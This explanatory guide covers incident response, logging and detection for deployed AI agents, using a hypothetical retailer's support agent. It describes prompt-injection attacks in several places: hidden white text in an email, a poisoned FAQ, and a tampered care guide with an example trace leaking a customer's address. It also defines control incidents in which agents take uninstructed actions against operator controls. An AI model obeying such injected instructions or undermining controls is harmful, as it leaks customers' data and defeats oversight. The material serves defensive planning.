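# Incident Response and Patch Deployment for AI Systems in Organisations

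## Deployed AI systems, AI incidents and what counts as a fix

Incident response is the work an organisation does when one of its computer systems fails or is attacked. People notice the problem, find out what happened, limit the damage, remove the cause and return the system to service. Patch deployment is the part of that work in which engineers install corrected software on the machines that need it. Both practices were developed for ordinary software. Organisations now also run AI systems, many of them built on language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. These systems also fail after release, but installing a new version often won't fix them, because the fault may be in an instruction, a document or a permission rather than in code.

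Responsibility usually falls on two organisations. The provider builds or hosts the model or AI product. The deployer uses the AI system in its own work or services.

### An example system

An online retailer runs a customer-service agent that answers chat messages and emails. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text, and this one can look up orders and issue small refunds. The retailer is the deployer, and it rents the model from a provider.

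| Part | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Reads the text it receives and produces an answer or a request to use a tool | The provider; the retailer can only choose among the versions on offer |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before any customer writes | The retailer, though the provider may add instructions of its own |
| Document retrieval | Finds relevant help pages and policies and adds them to the model's input | The retailer, including every employee who can edit those pages |
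| Memory | Keeps notes from earlier conversations for use in later ones | The retailer directly; customers indirectly, through what they write |
| Guardrails | Check inputs, outputs and actions from outside the model | The provider for its built-in filters, the retailer for its own rules |
| Database token | Lets the agent's software read and update customer records | The retailer, which issues the token and can restrict or revoke it |

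Suppose a customer asks whether she can still return a pair of boots. The agent's software searches the policy documents for passages that match her question, a step that engineers call retrieval, or RAG. It combines those passages with the system prompt, the stored notes about her and her message, and sends this input to the provider's model. The model may return an answer or a request to look up her order. If it requests a lookup, the software queries the customer database with the token, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. The finished answer passes through the guardrails and is sent to the customer. The linked record of all these steps is called a trace.

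The model receives the bundle as one run of text and cannot reliably tell the retailer's instructions from a sentence that a stranger planted in an email. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), lists a direct form, in which the attacker manipulates the model's input, and an indirect form, in which the attacker manipulates outside material that the model will consult. For the retailer's agent, that material could be an email, a web page or a document in the retrieval store.

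The token is a secret string of characters that the database accepts as proof of permission. Anyone with a copy can use it without such trickery.

### The SOC and the incident response life cycle

A security problem at the retailer would normally first reach the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for security events and starts the response. Much of the team's work is sorting incidents from other events. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login or a software update. Very few events turn out to be incidents. Incident handlers verify that an incident has occurred, collect and analyse evidence, decide what to deal with first, limit the damage, look for root causes and restore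 operations. They may be the organisation's own staff or a contractor's, and a small retailer may well buy the whole SOC as a service.

That guide, the standard reference for the job, is Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2025) announced in April 2025 that revision 3 had superseded the 2012 edition. The older edition described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues explain that they moved away from this model because incidents now happen often and recovery can take weeks or months. In 2012, incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two, so it was reasonable to wait until the end to draw lessons and use them in the next round of preparation.

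Revision 3 follows the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk. Govern, Identify and Protect cover setting policy, knowing what systems and risks the organisation has, and putting safeguards in place. This ongoing work supports incident response but is not part of it. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response. Lessons from all six functions feed into a category called Improvement at any time, including during an incident. Nelson and colleagues also dropped detailed technical instructions because these now change too fast for a fixed document to stay current.

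Several guides to AI incidents still use the four phases. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, attributes them to revision 3 itself. CoSAI maps the new functions correctly but arranges its workflow by the old phases. The difference matters little during an incident, because revision 3 includes a table that matches old phases to new functions and lets organisations use whichever model suits them. It matters more to someone judging the response afterwards, because under revision 3 a team that held back an urgent lesson until the closing review has done something wrong, even if the review was excellent.

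Experts disagree about whether either version suits AI. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued in an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) that responding to AI incidents is "not a new discipline", only the same planning cycle with new things to protect. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity agreed in the same programme that the life cycle still applies, but he saw a weakness in each phase once agents are involved. Containment, for example, has to limit what an agent is authorised to do, whereas responders used to cut off part of a network. The Japanese AI Safety Institute is more critical of existing frameworks, which it says deal poorly with decisions that nobody can observe and behaviour that nobody can control, but it also proposes extending them rather than replacing them. A deployer with a working response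 process has no good reason to build a separate one for AI.

### Definitions of an AI incident

Nelson and colleagues take their definition of an incident from US law. It covers any event that, without legal authority, endangers or is about to endanger the secrecy, accuracy or availability of data or of a computer system. It also covers actual or imminent breaches of the law or of security policies. This definition suits theft and sabotage, but it suits a chatbot that gives a customer false information much less well, because nobody has broken into anything.

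NIST held a workshop on the problem on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*. "AI under attack" covers adversaries who compromise the security of an AI system. Its working definition is close to the legal one, and names the AI system as the thing in jeopardy. Examples include prompt injection, model theft and data poisoning, which means corrupting the data that a model learns from. "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm from the development, use or failure of an AI system without such a compromise. Examples include criminals using a model to help build a weapon, and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

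Some attacks involve AI without affecting the victim's AI system, such as when a criminal uses a language model to write more convincing fraudulent emails. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) excludes this use of AI from the working definition of an attack on AI. If such an email fools one of the retailer's accountants, the SOC has an ordinary fraud case.

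The Japanese AI Safety Institute defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's behaviour departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards, by more than society or the organisation is prepared to tolerate. It warns that staff often can't tell at first that AI is involved. Many such cases enter the SOC as ordinary security incidents, and the AI connection becomes clear only when someone analyses the cause.

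In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) introduced a narrower term, "SI control incident", in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. SI stands for "super intelligence", which these agencies now use in place of "AI". In an SI control incident, an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set to define its task or keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but they say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The document has five stages: prepare, detect, respond,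 recover and report.

### Three cases at the retailer

An attacker emails the support address with a question about delivery times. Below the question, white text tells the agent to look up another customer and include her home address in the reply. The agent does so. This is clearly an attack under Raunak and Cihon's scheme, and it is also an AI incident under the Japanese definition, since no retailer would tolerate the leak. It is not a control incident, because NIST, NSA and CISA treat an action that results from prompt injection as instructed, here by the attacker. According to TechInformed, guidance on agents that CISA (2026) and partner agencies in several countries released in May describes this pattern as a "confused deputy", in which someone with few privileges manipulates a trusted agent into doing what they could not do themselves. The database log then records an ordinary query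 under the agent's own identity, so the SOC may have trouble seeing the attack.

Suppose a retailer's model invents a refund policy, telling a customer that she has 90 days to return her boots when the real limit is 30. There is no attacker, so this is a malfunction in NIST's terms, but only if it caused harm. If the customer never relied on the answer, it arguably wasn't an incident. The Japanese definition depends on how much error the retailer has decided to tolerate, so it is hard to apply if the retailer has never decided. The October definition doesn't cover a wrong answer alone. It does apply if the agent goes on to pay a refund that its operator had forbidden, because the agencies count unauthorised financial transactions among their examples. The mistake about the policy could be the same in both cases, and the difference is the agent's access to money.

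*A stolen integration token.* An attacker copies the database token from a developer's laptop and downloads customer records directly, without sending anything to the model. The legal definition of a cybersecurity incident fully covers this. The theft could reasonably count as an attack on AI too, because the credential belongs to the agent, but a lawyer could argue that the AI system was never in jeopardy. It isn't an AI incident under the Japanese definition, because the agent behaved correctly throughout, and it isn't a control incident either.

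So no single definition clearly covers all three cases. A retailer would miss the token theft if it used its AI response plan only for misbehaving models, and would miss the refund policy if it waited for evidence of an intruder. It is sensible to open an incident whenever any part of the system fails or is attacked in a way that causes or threatens harm, and to decide the category later. The category still matters for outside guidance, because Raunak and Cihon plan separate recommendations for attacks and malfunctions. Their malfunction work will focus particularly on national security and public safety, which a wrong answer about boots does not affect. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, lists an update of SP 800-61 among the areas for future work.

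### How often there is an attacker

Attackers seem to cause few AI incidents, based on one much-quoted figure. In 2021, In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, and the firm BNH.AI examined 169 AI incidents dating from 1988 to 2021. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of them were unintentional, meaning that no attacker took part, which leaves about eight attacks in 33 years.

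The figure covers past incidents and is a poor guide to what a SOC will see now. Every case came from public media, so the count favours failures that outsiders could notice, such as discrimination, over thefts that the victim never announced or never found. The count also ends before companies commonly connected language models to their email and customer records, so it predates attacks in which a stranger injects instructions into a support agent.

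Newer collections are much larger but have the same weakness. The OECD's monitor lists about 18,700 incidents and hazards, also drawn from news. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analyses 962 cases from the AI Incident Database and concedes that press reports are of limited use for learning how systems fail in practice. The AI Incident Database (2026) notes that its records cover only a fraction of what happens. Many entries in its round-up for early 2026 are deliberate scams, but this doesn't necessarily mark a change from In-Q-Tel's 95%. In a deepfake fraud the criminal uses AI as a tool, so those entries don't show how often criminals attack deployers' AI systems.

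A response process triggered only by signs of an intruder would have missed nearly all of In-Q-Tel's cases, though these numbers can't show the current ratio of attacks to malfunctions.

### What counts as a fix

A fix is any change meant to remove the cause of an incident, whether to the code, prompt, guardrails, data, permissions or model. "Patch" is best kept for software updates. Switching off the retailer's agent is containment, because it stops the harm but the cause is still there when the agent is switched back on.

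With ordinary software, a developer can often reproduce a fault, find the line of code responsible and change it, after which the same input gives the right result every time. A language model, by contrast, builds its answer piece by piece, and at each step the software usually picks at random among the more likely continuations. The same question about boots may produce the correct policy 49 times and an invented one the fiftieth time. If an engineer replays the customer's message once and gets a correct answer, that is weak evidence that the system is working properly. The AI Safety Institute lists this low reproducibility as one of the reasons root causes are hard to find.

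Another obstacle is that the error may have more than one cause. The 90-day promise could come from an old help page, a search that retrieved another country's policy, or an instruction in the system prompt to be generous. It could also come from a note in memory or a change the provider made to the model. Two of these may cause harm only in combination. For example, the old page might have been harmless until a new model gave it more weight. Brennen warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong, and she recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment to cover that time.

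Because the model's output varies, rewording the system prompt may make the wrong answer rarer without eliminating it. If the agent handles 10,000 questions about returns a month and gets 2% of them wrong, it gives 200 bad answers. A new prompt that cuts the error rate to 0.2% still leaves about 20 customers a month with false information. The retailer may decide to accept that and correct the errors by hand.

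The same arithmetic is much less comforting when an attacker can keep trying. If a new guardrail lets through 1% of injected emails and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who rewords the email after each failure may do better.

Other fixes block an attack completely. Once the retailer revokes the stolen token, the database rejects every later request that uses it. If the retailer limits the agent to looking up the customer it is serving, and the database enforces that limit, no injected email can extract anyone else's address, even though the model is still as easy to manipulate as before.

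## Preparing an inventory, roles and the authority to switch a system off

When the retailer's agent misbehaves, the SOC analyst on duty needs to know which model it runs on, what data it can reach, whom to call and whether she may switch it off. The retailer can record this in an afternoon beforehand, but finding it out during an incident can take hours. Microsoft says that every question answered before an incident saves time during it.

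### The inventory

An inventory lists the AI systems an organisation runs, with enough detail for a stranger to act on. CoSAI asks for each model's owner, data, risks and importance to the business, and for a record of prompts, datasets and dependencies. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services, in NIST's workshop programme, adds assets that are new to incident responders. They include the tools an agent can call and vector stores, databases that let software search documents by meaning. An entry for the retailer's agent might look like this (the details are invented):

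| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Customer-service agent for chat and email |
| Business owner | Helen Marsh, head of customer service; deputy: the duty manager |
| Engineer | Tom Reid; out of hours: the on-call engineer's phone |
| What it may do alone | Answer questions, look up orders, refund up to $40 |
| Model version | The provider's release of 14 August 2026, pinned |
| System prompt version | 31, live since 2 November 2026; version 30 kept |
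| Data sources | Help pages, returns policy, customer database, notes from earlier chats |
| Tokens | "support-agent-07" for the customer database, kept in the password vault; the nightly sales report uses it too |
| Vendor contact | The provider's 24-hour security line and the contract number |
| Off switch | "Send all chats to staff" in the support console |
| Who may use it | The SOC analyst on shift, the on-call engineer, Marsh |
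| Last shutdown test | 17 November 2026; took four minutes |

"Pinned" means that the provider keeps serving that version until the retailer chooses another. The entry gives the token's name and location but not the token itself, because a thief who found the inventory could otherwise use the token to access the database.

If the agent starts promising 90-day returns, Reid can see that the prompt changed on 2 November and that the old version is still available. If someone steals the token, the analyst can see that revoking it will also break the sales report. She'll probably revoke it anyway, but she can warn the finance team.

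CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) schedules an inventory of current and planned systems for the first week of a 30-day planning phase. Asking department heads will miss tools that employees adopted without permission, which CoSAI calls shadow AI, so it also suggests checking network traffic for calls to AI services and departmental spending for AI subscriptions.

Entries go out of date quickly, and a wrong entry can be worse than a blank one because the analyst will trust it. The Japanese AI Safety Institute wants developers and providers to update the record whenever a component changes. It points to work by the G7 countries on a "software bill of materials" for AI, a machine-readable list of a system's components that would be generated automatically. Such a list also shows where the components came from, but it doesn't replace logs because it can't show how the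 system behaves.

### Who declares an incident and who takes the model offline

The privacy professionals' association IAPP suggests asking whether employees could say today who can make the "no-go" decision to stop operations. CoSAI provides a sample matrix for dividing responsibilities among an incident commander (who runs the response), an AI engineer, legal and compliance staff, and communications staff. The responsible person does the work, and the accountable person answers for it. Consulted people give their views beforehand, while informed people only need to be told.

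The engineer is responsible for declaring an incident and the commander is accountable, while the lawyers and communications staff are informed. The engineer carries out the technical investigation and is accountable for it, consulting the commander. The engineer also takes the model offline, but the commander is accountable, and they consult the lawyers and inform communications staff. Communications staff make public statements, for which the lawyers are accountable, with the commander consulted and the engineer informed. The engineer writes the closing report, for which the commander is accountable, and the lawyers and communications staff are consulted.

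Suppose the retailer copies this matrix unchanged. At 2:10 on a Sunday morning, the SOC analyst sees that the agent has emailed three customers' addresses to strangers. Marsh, who owns the system, and Reid are both asleep. The matrix has no role for Marsh or the analyst. Read literally, it requires the analyst to wake Reid to declare an incident, and a commander must approve the shutdown and a lawyer must give a view before Reid acts. If each person takes 15 minutes to reach, the agent keeps answering emails for another 45 minutes.

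CoSAI offers the matrix as an example to adapt. The retailer could assign the commander's role to a shift, so that someone who is awake always holds it. It could also consult the lawyers in advance by having them approve a list of triggers, such as any disclosure of one customer's data to another. The analyst could then switch the agent off as soon as she sees a trigger and tell the lawyers in the morning.

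Giving a junior employee the authority to switch off an AI system will lead to some unnecessary shutdowns. These do little harm when the system is a shop's chat agent, since customers who write at night wait until staff arrive. A hospital that uses AI to sort emergency calls would have to be more careful, because stopping the system could also hurt people. It would probably want a senior clinician on call to make the decision and a manual procedure ready to take over.

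CoSAI's 2026 framework has a more detailed example for agents, with five levels of intervention:

| Intervention | Trigger | Response time | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft guidance | Minor breach of a threshold | No fixed time | Software |
| Active redirection | Agent approaches a boundary | 5 minutes | AI operations staff |
| Pause and review | Policy breach | 1 minute | Senior AI operations staff |
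| Immediate halt | Safety violation | 10 seconds | Incident commander |
| Emergency shutdown | "Existential risk" | Immediate | Chief information security officer or another executive |

The time limit gets shorter as the required rank rises, but a night shift needs the reverse. No commander will answer a phone, understand the problem and give an order in ten seconds. To meet that limit, a retailer has to let software stop the agent under rules the commander approved earlier, or authorise whoever is watching the screen to stop it.

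### Provider and deployer duties

The retailer can stop its own agent but can't repair the provider's model. CoSAI's 2025 framework makes providers responsible for a robust and safe model, secure hosting and standard guardrails. "Consumers", meaning application developers and the organisations that use their products, are responsible for prompts, the information given to the model, their own filters, compliance monitoring and incident detection. The retailer, rather than the provider, is therefore responsible for noticing the leaked addresses.

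This split is too coarse when several companies supply parts of one system. In *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026), CoSAI describes a familiar argument in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider points to its customer and the application team blames the model. Its May 2026 framework tries to prevent this by giving each component exactly one accountable party. It sorts the components into five layers:

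- business and usage, which includes regulation and company policy
- information, meaning the data and the rules for its use
- the application
- the platform that runs it
- the model provider

CoSAI works through a case much like the white-text email, in which a prompt injection gets past a customer chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for isolating its customers' systems from one another, which limits how far the damage spreads. The application developer should have supplied guardrails and access controls that kept the chatbot away from the data. The deployer is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and maintaining a response procedure. If the retailer built its agent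 on a rented model, it is both developer and deployer, so it is responsible for most of the repairs.

Who owns the system prompt depends on what the retailer bought. CoSAI says the customer owns it when building on rented infrastructure or a managed platform, and the application developer owns it in a finished product. CoSAI also makes that developer responsible for the retrieved documents. This seems wrong for a retailer whose own employees edit the help pages, since the developer can't know when one of them lists the wrong return period.

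CoSAI also breaks its own rule of one accountable party. On a managed platform, responsibility for retrieved documents is "shared". For highly autonomous agents, the developer and the supplier of the agent platform share accountability for the agent's behaviour. The framework sets no consequences for a party that fails in its duties, so the retailer should settle these cases in its contracts. It could ask for a 24-hour contact, a deadline for reporting incidents, notice of model changes and continued access to the previous version.

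None of this protects the deployer from customers' claims. CoSAI reports that Air Canada had to pay $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the airline's policy on bereavement fares, although the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. A retailer whose agent wrongly promises 90-day returns should expect the same argument to fail.

### The short-term containment plan

Brennen recommends a short-term containment plan that sets out what to do with the system while engineers look for the cause of a fault, which may take weeks. Without one, managers must choose between leaving a faulty system running and closing a service that customers need.

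The retailer's plan might keep the agent for delivery questions, remove its power to pay refunds and send all questions about returns to staff. Before launch, somebody should check that there are enough staff to answer them. At 10,000 such questions a month, or about 330 a day, and six minutes each, the work takes 33 hours a day, so the retailer would need about five extra people every day of the investigation. If it can't find them, it needs a different plan, perhaps a fixed web page that states the returns policy.

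Brennen also lists nine topics for the wider incident policy. The policy should specify who takes part in the response, who makes decisions during an incident, who is accountable for the response and who revises the procedures over time. It should also cover triage (deciding which incidents are most urgent), how to reproduce and verify an incident, and communication during and after it.

The remaining two topics matter most when there is an attacker. "Surveillance vs. interdiction" is the choice between watching intruders to learn more and stopping them at once. If a retailer's agent is leaking addresses, watching lets more of them leak, so the policy should probably favour stopping. Chain of custody is a record of who has handled the affected systems and data, which helps show later that nobody altered the evidence.

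### Observability and controllability

How well a containment plan works depends on what the AI Safety Institute calls observability and controllability. Observability is how far staff can monitor the basis of the system's decisions, its internal state and its data flows in real time. Controllability is how far they can limit the effects of its autonomous behaviour. The institute combines the two into four quadrants, shown here with examples from the retailer.

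| Observable? | Controllable? | What the institute expects | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "Ideal": rapid containment and recovery | The database log shows a thief's queries, and staff can revoke the token |
| Yes | No | "Limited control": staff recognise the fault but can't intervene | A model update causes errors, and the provider has withdrawn the old version |
| No | Yes | "Limited observation": staff can't identify the cause and take excessive measures | The agent invents policies, nobody recorded which pages it retrieved, and staff shut down the whole service |
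| No | No | "Unmanaged": the most dangerous situation | An outside tool keeps notes on customers that the retailer can neither read nor delete |

The third row describes the common temptation to shut everything down. If staff don't know whether a bad answer came from a help page, the memory or the model, that is the only safe step. The institute also blames excessive shutdowns on poor controllability, although its quadrants don't show this. In one of its examples, a document store contains personal information by mistake and staff can't isolate the affected files, so they may have to shut down the whole system. A retailer that wants to avoid needless shutdowns therefore needs good records and separate switches for the parts of its agent.

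The institute supports its scheme with hypothetical cases, so its predictions, though reasonable, are untested. The quadrants are still useful for planning if the retailer rates each part of the agent separately. A single rating for the whole agent would hide that the retailer can revoke the token in seconds but can't inspect the model at all.

### Exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident while a facilitator feeds them new information. CoSAI recommends one every quarter, with varied scenarios and staff from several departments. In-Q-Tel's version is a 60-minute role-play. Brennen describes one scenario in which a data scientist finds bias in a tool that officials are using to judge whether a politically dangerous video is fake. Saul wants machine-learning engineers to take part, because recovery depends on specialists who may never have worked on an incident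 response.

The AI Safety Institute's poisoned-FAQ scenario is easy to adapt for the retailer. In the original, an attacker hides an instruction in a company's FAQ data, and its call-centre AI starts telling customers that all returns are free. The claim spreads on social media and return requests overwhelm the warehouse. The model's developer and the firm that customised it both report nothing wrong, and the company suspends its use of AI. A one-hour version could run as follows:

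1. *Minutes 0 to 10.* It is 2 p.m. on a Thursday in December. A popular post shows the agent promising free returns on everything. The group decides whether this is an incident, and someone declares it.
2. *Minutes 10 to 20.* Return requests have tripled and Marsh is on a flight. The facilitator asks who may switch the agent off, then has that person open the inventory and find the switch.
3. *Minutes 20 to 35.* The provider says that its model is working normally, and Reid finds the system prompt unchanged. The group has to say which record would reveal the cause. The facilitator hands over a list of retrieved documents only if the retailer really keeps one.
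4. *Minutes 35 to 45.* The list leads to a help page that a contractor's account edited overnight. The group works out whether it can remove that page alone, and who else could have changed it.
5. *Minutes 45 to 55.* By now 1,900 customers have the promise in writing. Legal and communications staff decide whether to honour it and who will tell them.
6. *Minutes 55 to 60.* Everyone names one question they couldn't answer. Each question gets an owner and a deadline.

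Participants should use only the contacts, records and permissions that exist on the day. Otherwise they tend to solve the problem with resources that are still only planned, such as a log that hasn't been built.

A tabletop exercise tests decisions but can't show whether the off switch works. CoSAI recommends also running technical drills in which staff practise containment and measure how long it takes. Its 2026 framework ties the frequency of testing to a scale of autonomy from L0, where the system only provides information, to L5, where it makes decisions across several fields and people review them afterwards. The framework calls for quarterly tests of human override at L2 and L3, and a test of the kill switch every month or after each deployment at L4 and L5. The retailer's agent is at about L4 because it pays small refunds without approval and staff deal only with exceptions. The retailer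 should hold at least one of its drills at night.

### Surveys of readiness

ISACA, a professional association for auditors, security staff and related occupations, asked more than 3,400 people in these fields worldwide how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system because of a security incident. In the first results, released in March (ISACA, 2026), 56% didn't know, 32% believed it would take no more than an hour and 7% expected it to take longer. Among European respondents, 59% didn't know and 21% thought they could do it within half an hour.

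The poll also found uncertainty about who is responsible if an AI system causes serious harm. Of the respondents, 28% would hold the board or executives ultimately responsible, 18% the chief information or technology officer and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% didn't know. Only 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators.

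ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (May 2026) adds that 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, Tamim Ahmed reports that only 12% had such a process and tested it regularly. The share of organisations with a formal, comprehensive AI policy rose from 28% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, but as Ahmed argues, a real incident also calls for clear ownership, decision authority and tested procedures.

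ISACA sells AI training and credentials and advertises them in the same announcements as the poll results. This gives ISACA a reason to emphasise gaps that training might fill, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

The poll measures what respondents know or believe, which may differ from what their organisations can do. An auditor may answer "don't know" even though an engineer in the same organisation could stop the system in a minute, so the 56% doesn't mean that most organisations are unable to halt their AI systems. It's still a bad sign, because the respondents include security staff who may have to act when that engineer is unavailable.

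The confident answers deserve more suspicion, because at least 20% of all respondents expect to halt a system within an hour without a regularly tested process, even if everyone who has such a process was among the 32% who expected to halt one that quickly. An hour may also be far too long. If the retailer's agent wrongly pays one $40 refund a minute, the retailer loses $2,400 in an hour. Anyone judging the retailer's readiness should ask when it last tested a shutdown, how long the shutdown took, and whether the person who carried it out would be the one on duty at night.

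## Logging and detecting incidents

The authority to switch off an agent is useful only if somebody notices that it has gone wrong. The retailer therefore needs a record of what its agent does with each request and a way to search that record for problems. Investigators later depend on the same record and can't recover details missing from it.

### What to record for each request

The fields below come mostly from CoSAI's lists of what to log. The questions are ones the retailer's staff might ask.

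| Field | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Time | What happened first, and which other logs cover the same moment? |
| Identity of the customer, and of the account the agent used | Who asked, and with whose permissions did the agent act? |
| Prompt, as the model received it | Did the customer write the instruction, or did it come from somewhere else? |
| Output, before and after the guardrails | What did the model produce, and what did the customer see? |
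| Model version requested, and version that answered | Did the provider change something? |
| System prompt version | Did one of our own edits cause this? |
| Retrieved documents, with their versions | Which page supplied the bad text, and who else got an answer based on it? |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | What did the agent do, and to whose data? |
| Guardrail results | Did the filter miss the attack, or did it raise a flag that nobody read? |
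| Length of input and output, and response time | Is somebody copying our data in bulk or running up the bill? |
| Trace and conversation identifiers | Which of these records belong together? |

CoSAI wants organisations to preserve the raw output, because someone like Reid may be unable to recreate a bad answer. It also lists a confidence score, but that seems less useful here because the provider may not supply one, and a model can give a high score to a returns policy it invented.

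### A trace of an injected document

Suppose the retailer loads care guides from its suppliers into the agent's document store. An attacker breaks into a supplier's account and adds a line to the guide for a boot called the Alder. It tells the agent to look up customer 20417 whenever anyone asks about waterproofing, and to include her delivery address in the answer. The attacker then signs in to the shop as customer 31552 and opens a chat. The trace might look like this:

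| Time | Step | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07.1 | Message arrives | Customer 31552 asks how to waterproof Alder boots; input guardrail passes it |
| 14:02:07.3 | Retrieval | Care guide 112, version 9, relevance 0.94; help page 31, version 4, relevance 0.71 |
| 14:02:07.6 | First model call | System prompt 31; model release of 14 August; output is a request to look up customer 20417 |
| 14:02:09.0 | Tool call | "Look up customer", argument 20417, token "support-agent-07"; result is a name and address |
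| 14:02:09.2 | Second model call | Output is advice about wax, followed by the address |
| 14:02:11.0 | Output guardrail | Passes, because the agent may quote addresses when it confirms deliveries |

The attack becomes visible at 14:02:07.6, when the model requests the record of customer 20417 while responding to customer 31552. The attacker's message doesn't contain the number 20417, so it must have come from another part of the input. Version 9 of the care guide contains it. The input guardrail worked as designed, since the message was harmless and nobody had set the guardrail to check documents. As with the white-text email, the database's own log shows only a routine query.

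If the trace named care guide 112 but not its version, the attacker could hide the attack by restoring the original text afterwards, and Reid would find only a harmless page about wax.

### From the agent to the SOC's log system

A SOC usually gathers logs from many sources in a central security information and event management (SIEM) system, which runs detection rules over them. CoSAI recommends sending AI records there too, so that analysts can connect them with logins and network traffic. In the Alder case, an analyst could then connect the chat to an unusual login on the supplier's account the night before.

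The records need a common format, and the open-source project OpenTelemetry provides one. It calls each step of a trace a span. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives standard names to the details of each span. For example, "gen_ai.request.model" is the model the software requested, and "gen_ai.response.model" is the model that generated the response.

The default settings leave out much of what an investigator needs. Software that follows the conventions records prompts, outputs, retrieved documents and the arguments of tool calls only if the organisation opts in. By default, the Alder trace would show a retrieval, two model calls and a customer lookup, with times but without the customer number. A customer checking on her own order would leave the same trace. Even if the retailer opts in, it has to add document versions and the customer's identity itself. OpenTelemetry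 specifies an identifier and a relevance score for each document but no version, and its fields for a model call don't cover who the customer is.

A program called a collector often runs between the agent and the SIEM. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) describes one that receives the records, converts different field names to a common set, removes sensitive content and forwards the rest. Honeycomb sells a destination for these records, but a collector can also send a copy to the SIEM.

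Providers have begun to supply part of the trace. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a public beta in October that sends OpenTelemetry traces from its Claude platform to customers' existing tools. Some companies instead route all their model traffic through a gateway and log it there. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) warns that a gateway misses whatever doesn't pass through it, such as retrieval and tools that run inside the application. The warning carries some weight because TrueFoundry, which published it on its blog, sells a gateway.

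The conventions are unfinished. Wang reports that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and on 21 August still had the status "Development" and no official release. In October, Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望*, still described them as unstable and warned that different software may use old and new names for the same field, so a dashboard that filters on one name will silently miss records that use the other. A detection rule in the SIEM can fail in the same way. If an update renames the field for tool arguments, a rule that looks for mismatched customer numbers in that field will stop finding them.

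An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system has stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry, 2026). To tell which, the retailer can test the agent every ten minutes with a harmless request that breaks a rule, and alert the SOC if the expected record doesn't arrive. It can also compare the number of replies sent with the number of traces received.

The retailer can start before the standard is finished by choosing one version of the field names and testing against it. However, OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that connecting each new AI framework takes substantial engineering time. The project is testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

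### Detection methods

| Method | What it catches at the retailer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on tool calls | A lookup of the wrong customer; a refund above $40 | False answers; harmful actions that stay within the rules |
| Classifiers on prompts and outputs | Familiar wordings of an injection; abusive replies; card numbers in an answer | New wordings; polite falsehoods |
| Usage anomalies | A thief who downloads thousands of records at 3 a.m. | A single lookup; a patient thief |
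| Drift measures | A jump in the share of replies that promise a refund | Rare faults; changes that cancel out in the average |
| Planted decoy data | Anyone who opens the record of a customer who doesn't exist | Attackers who never touch a decoy; false answers |
| User reports | The 90-day promise; odd replies that no rule anticipated | Leaks that the victim can't see |

A classifier here is a program, often a smaller language model, that scores text for signs of trouble. Because it reads the attacker's text, an attacker can try to manipulate it too, and CoSAI advises protecting any monitoring tool built on a language model. Some signs can be detected without a model. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes invisible Unicode characters that a model can read but a person can't see. Apart from a few flag emoji,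 customers have almost no reason to send these characters, so a simple rule for detecting them should raise few false alarms.

The stolen database token is harder to detect, because the thief never contacts the model and the agent's traces don't record the thief's queries. The retailer can detect the theft by comparing the database's query log with those traces. Each query the agent makes should match a tool call in a trace, so a query that uses the agent's token without a matching tool call came from someone or something else.

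At this retailer, false alarms could come from the nightly sales report, which shares the token. The report would set off the alert every night and open any decoy record in the customer table. If the SOC sets its rules to ignore the token between 1 and 2 a.m., a thief can use it undetected for that hour. Giving the report its own token solves the problem for both the alert and the decoy records.

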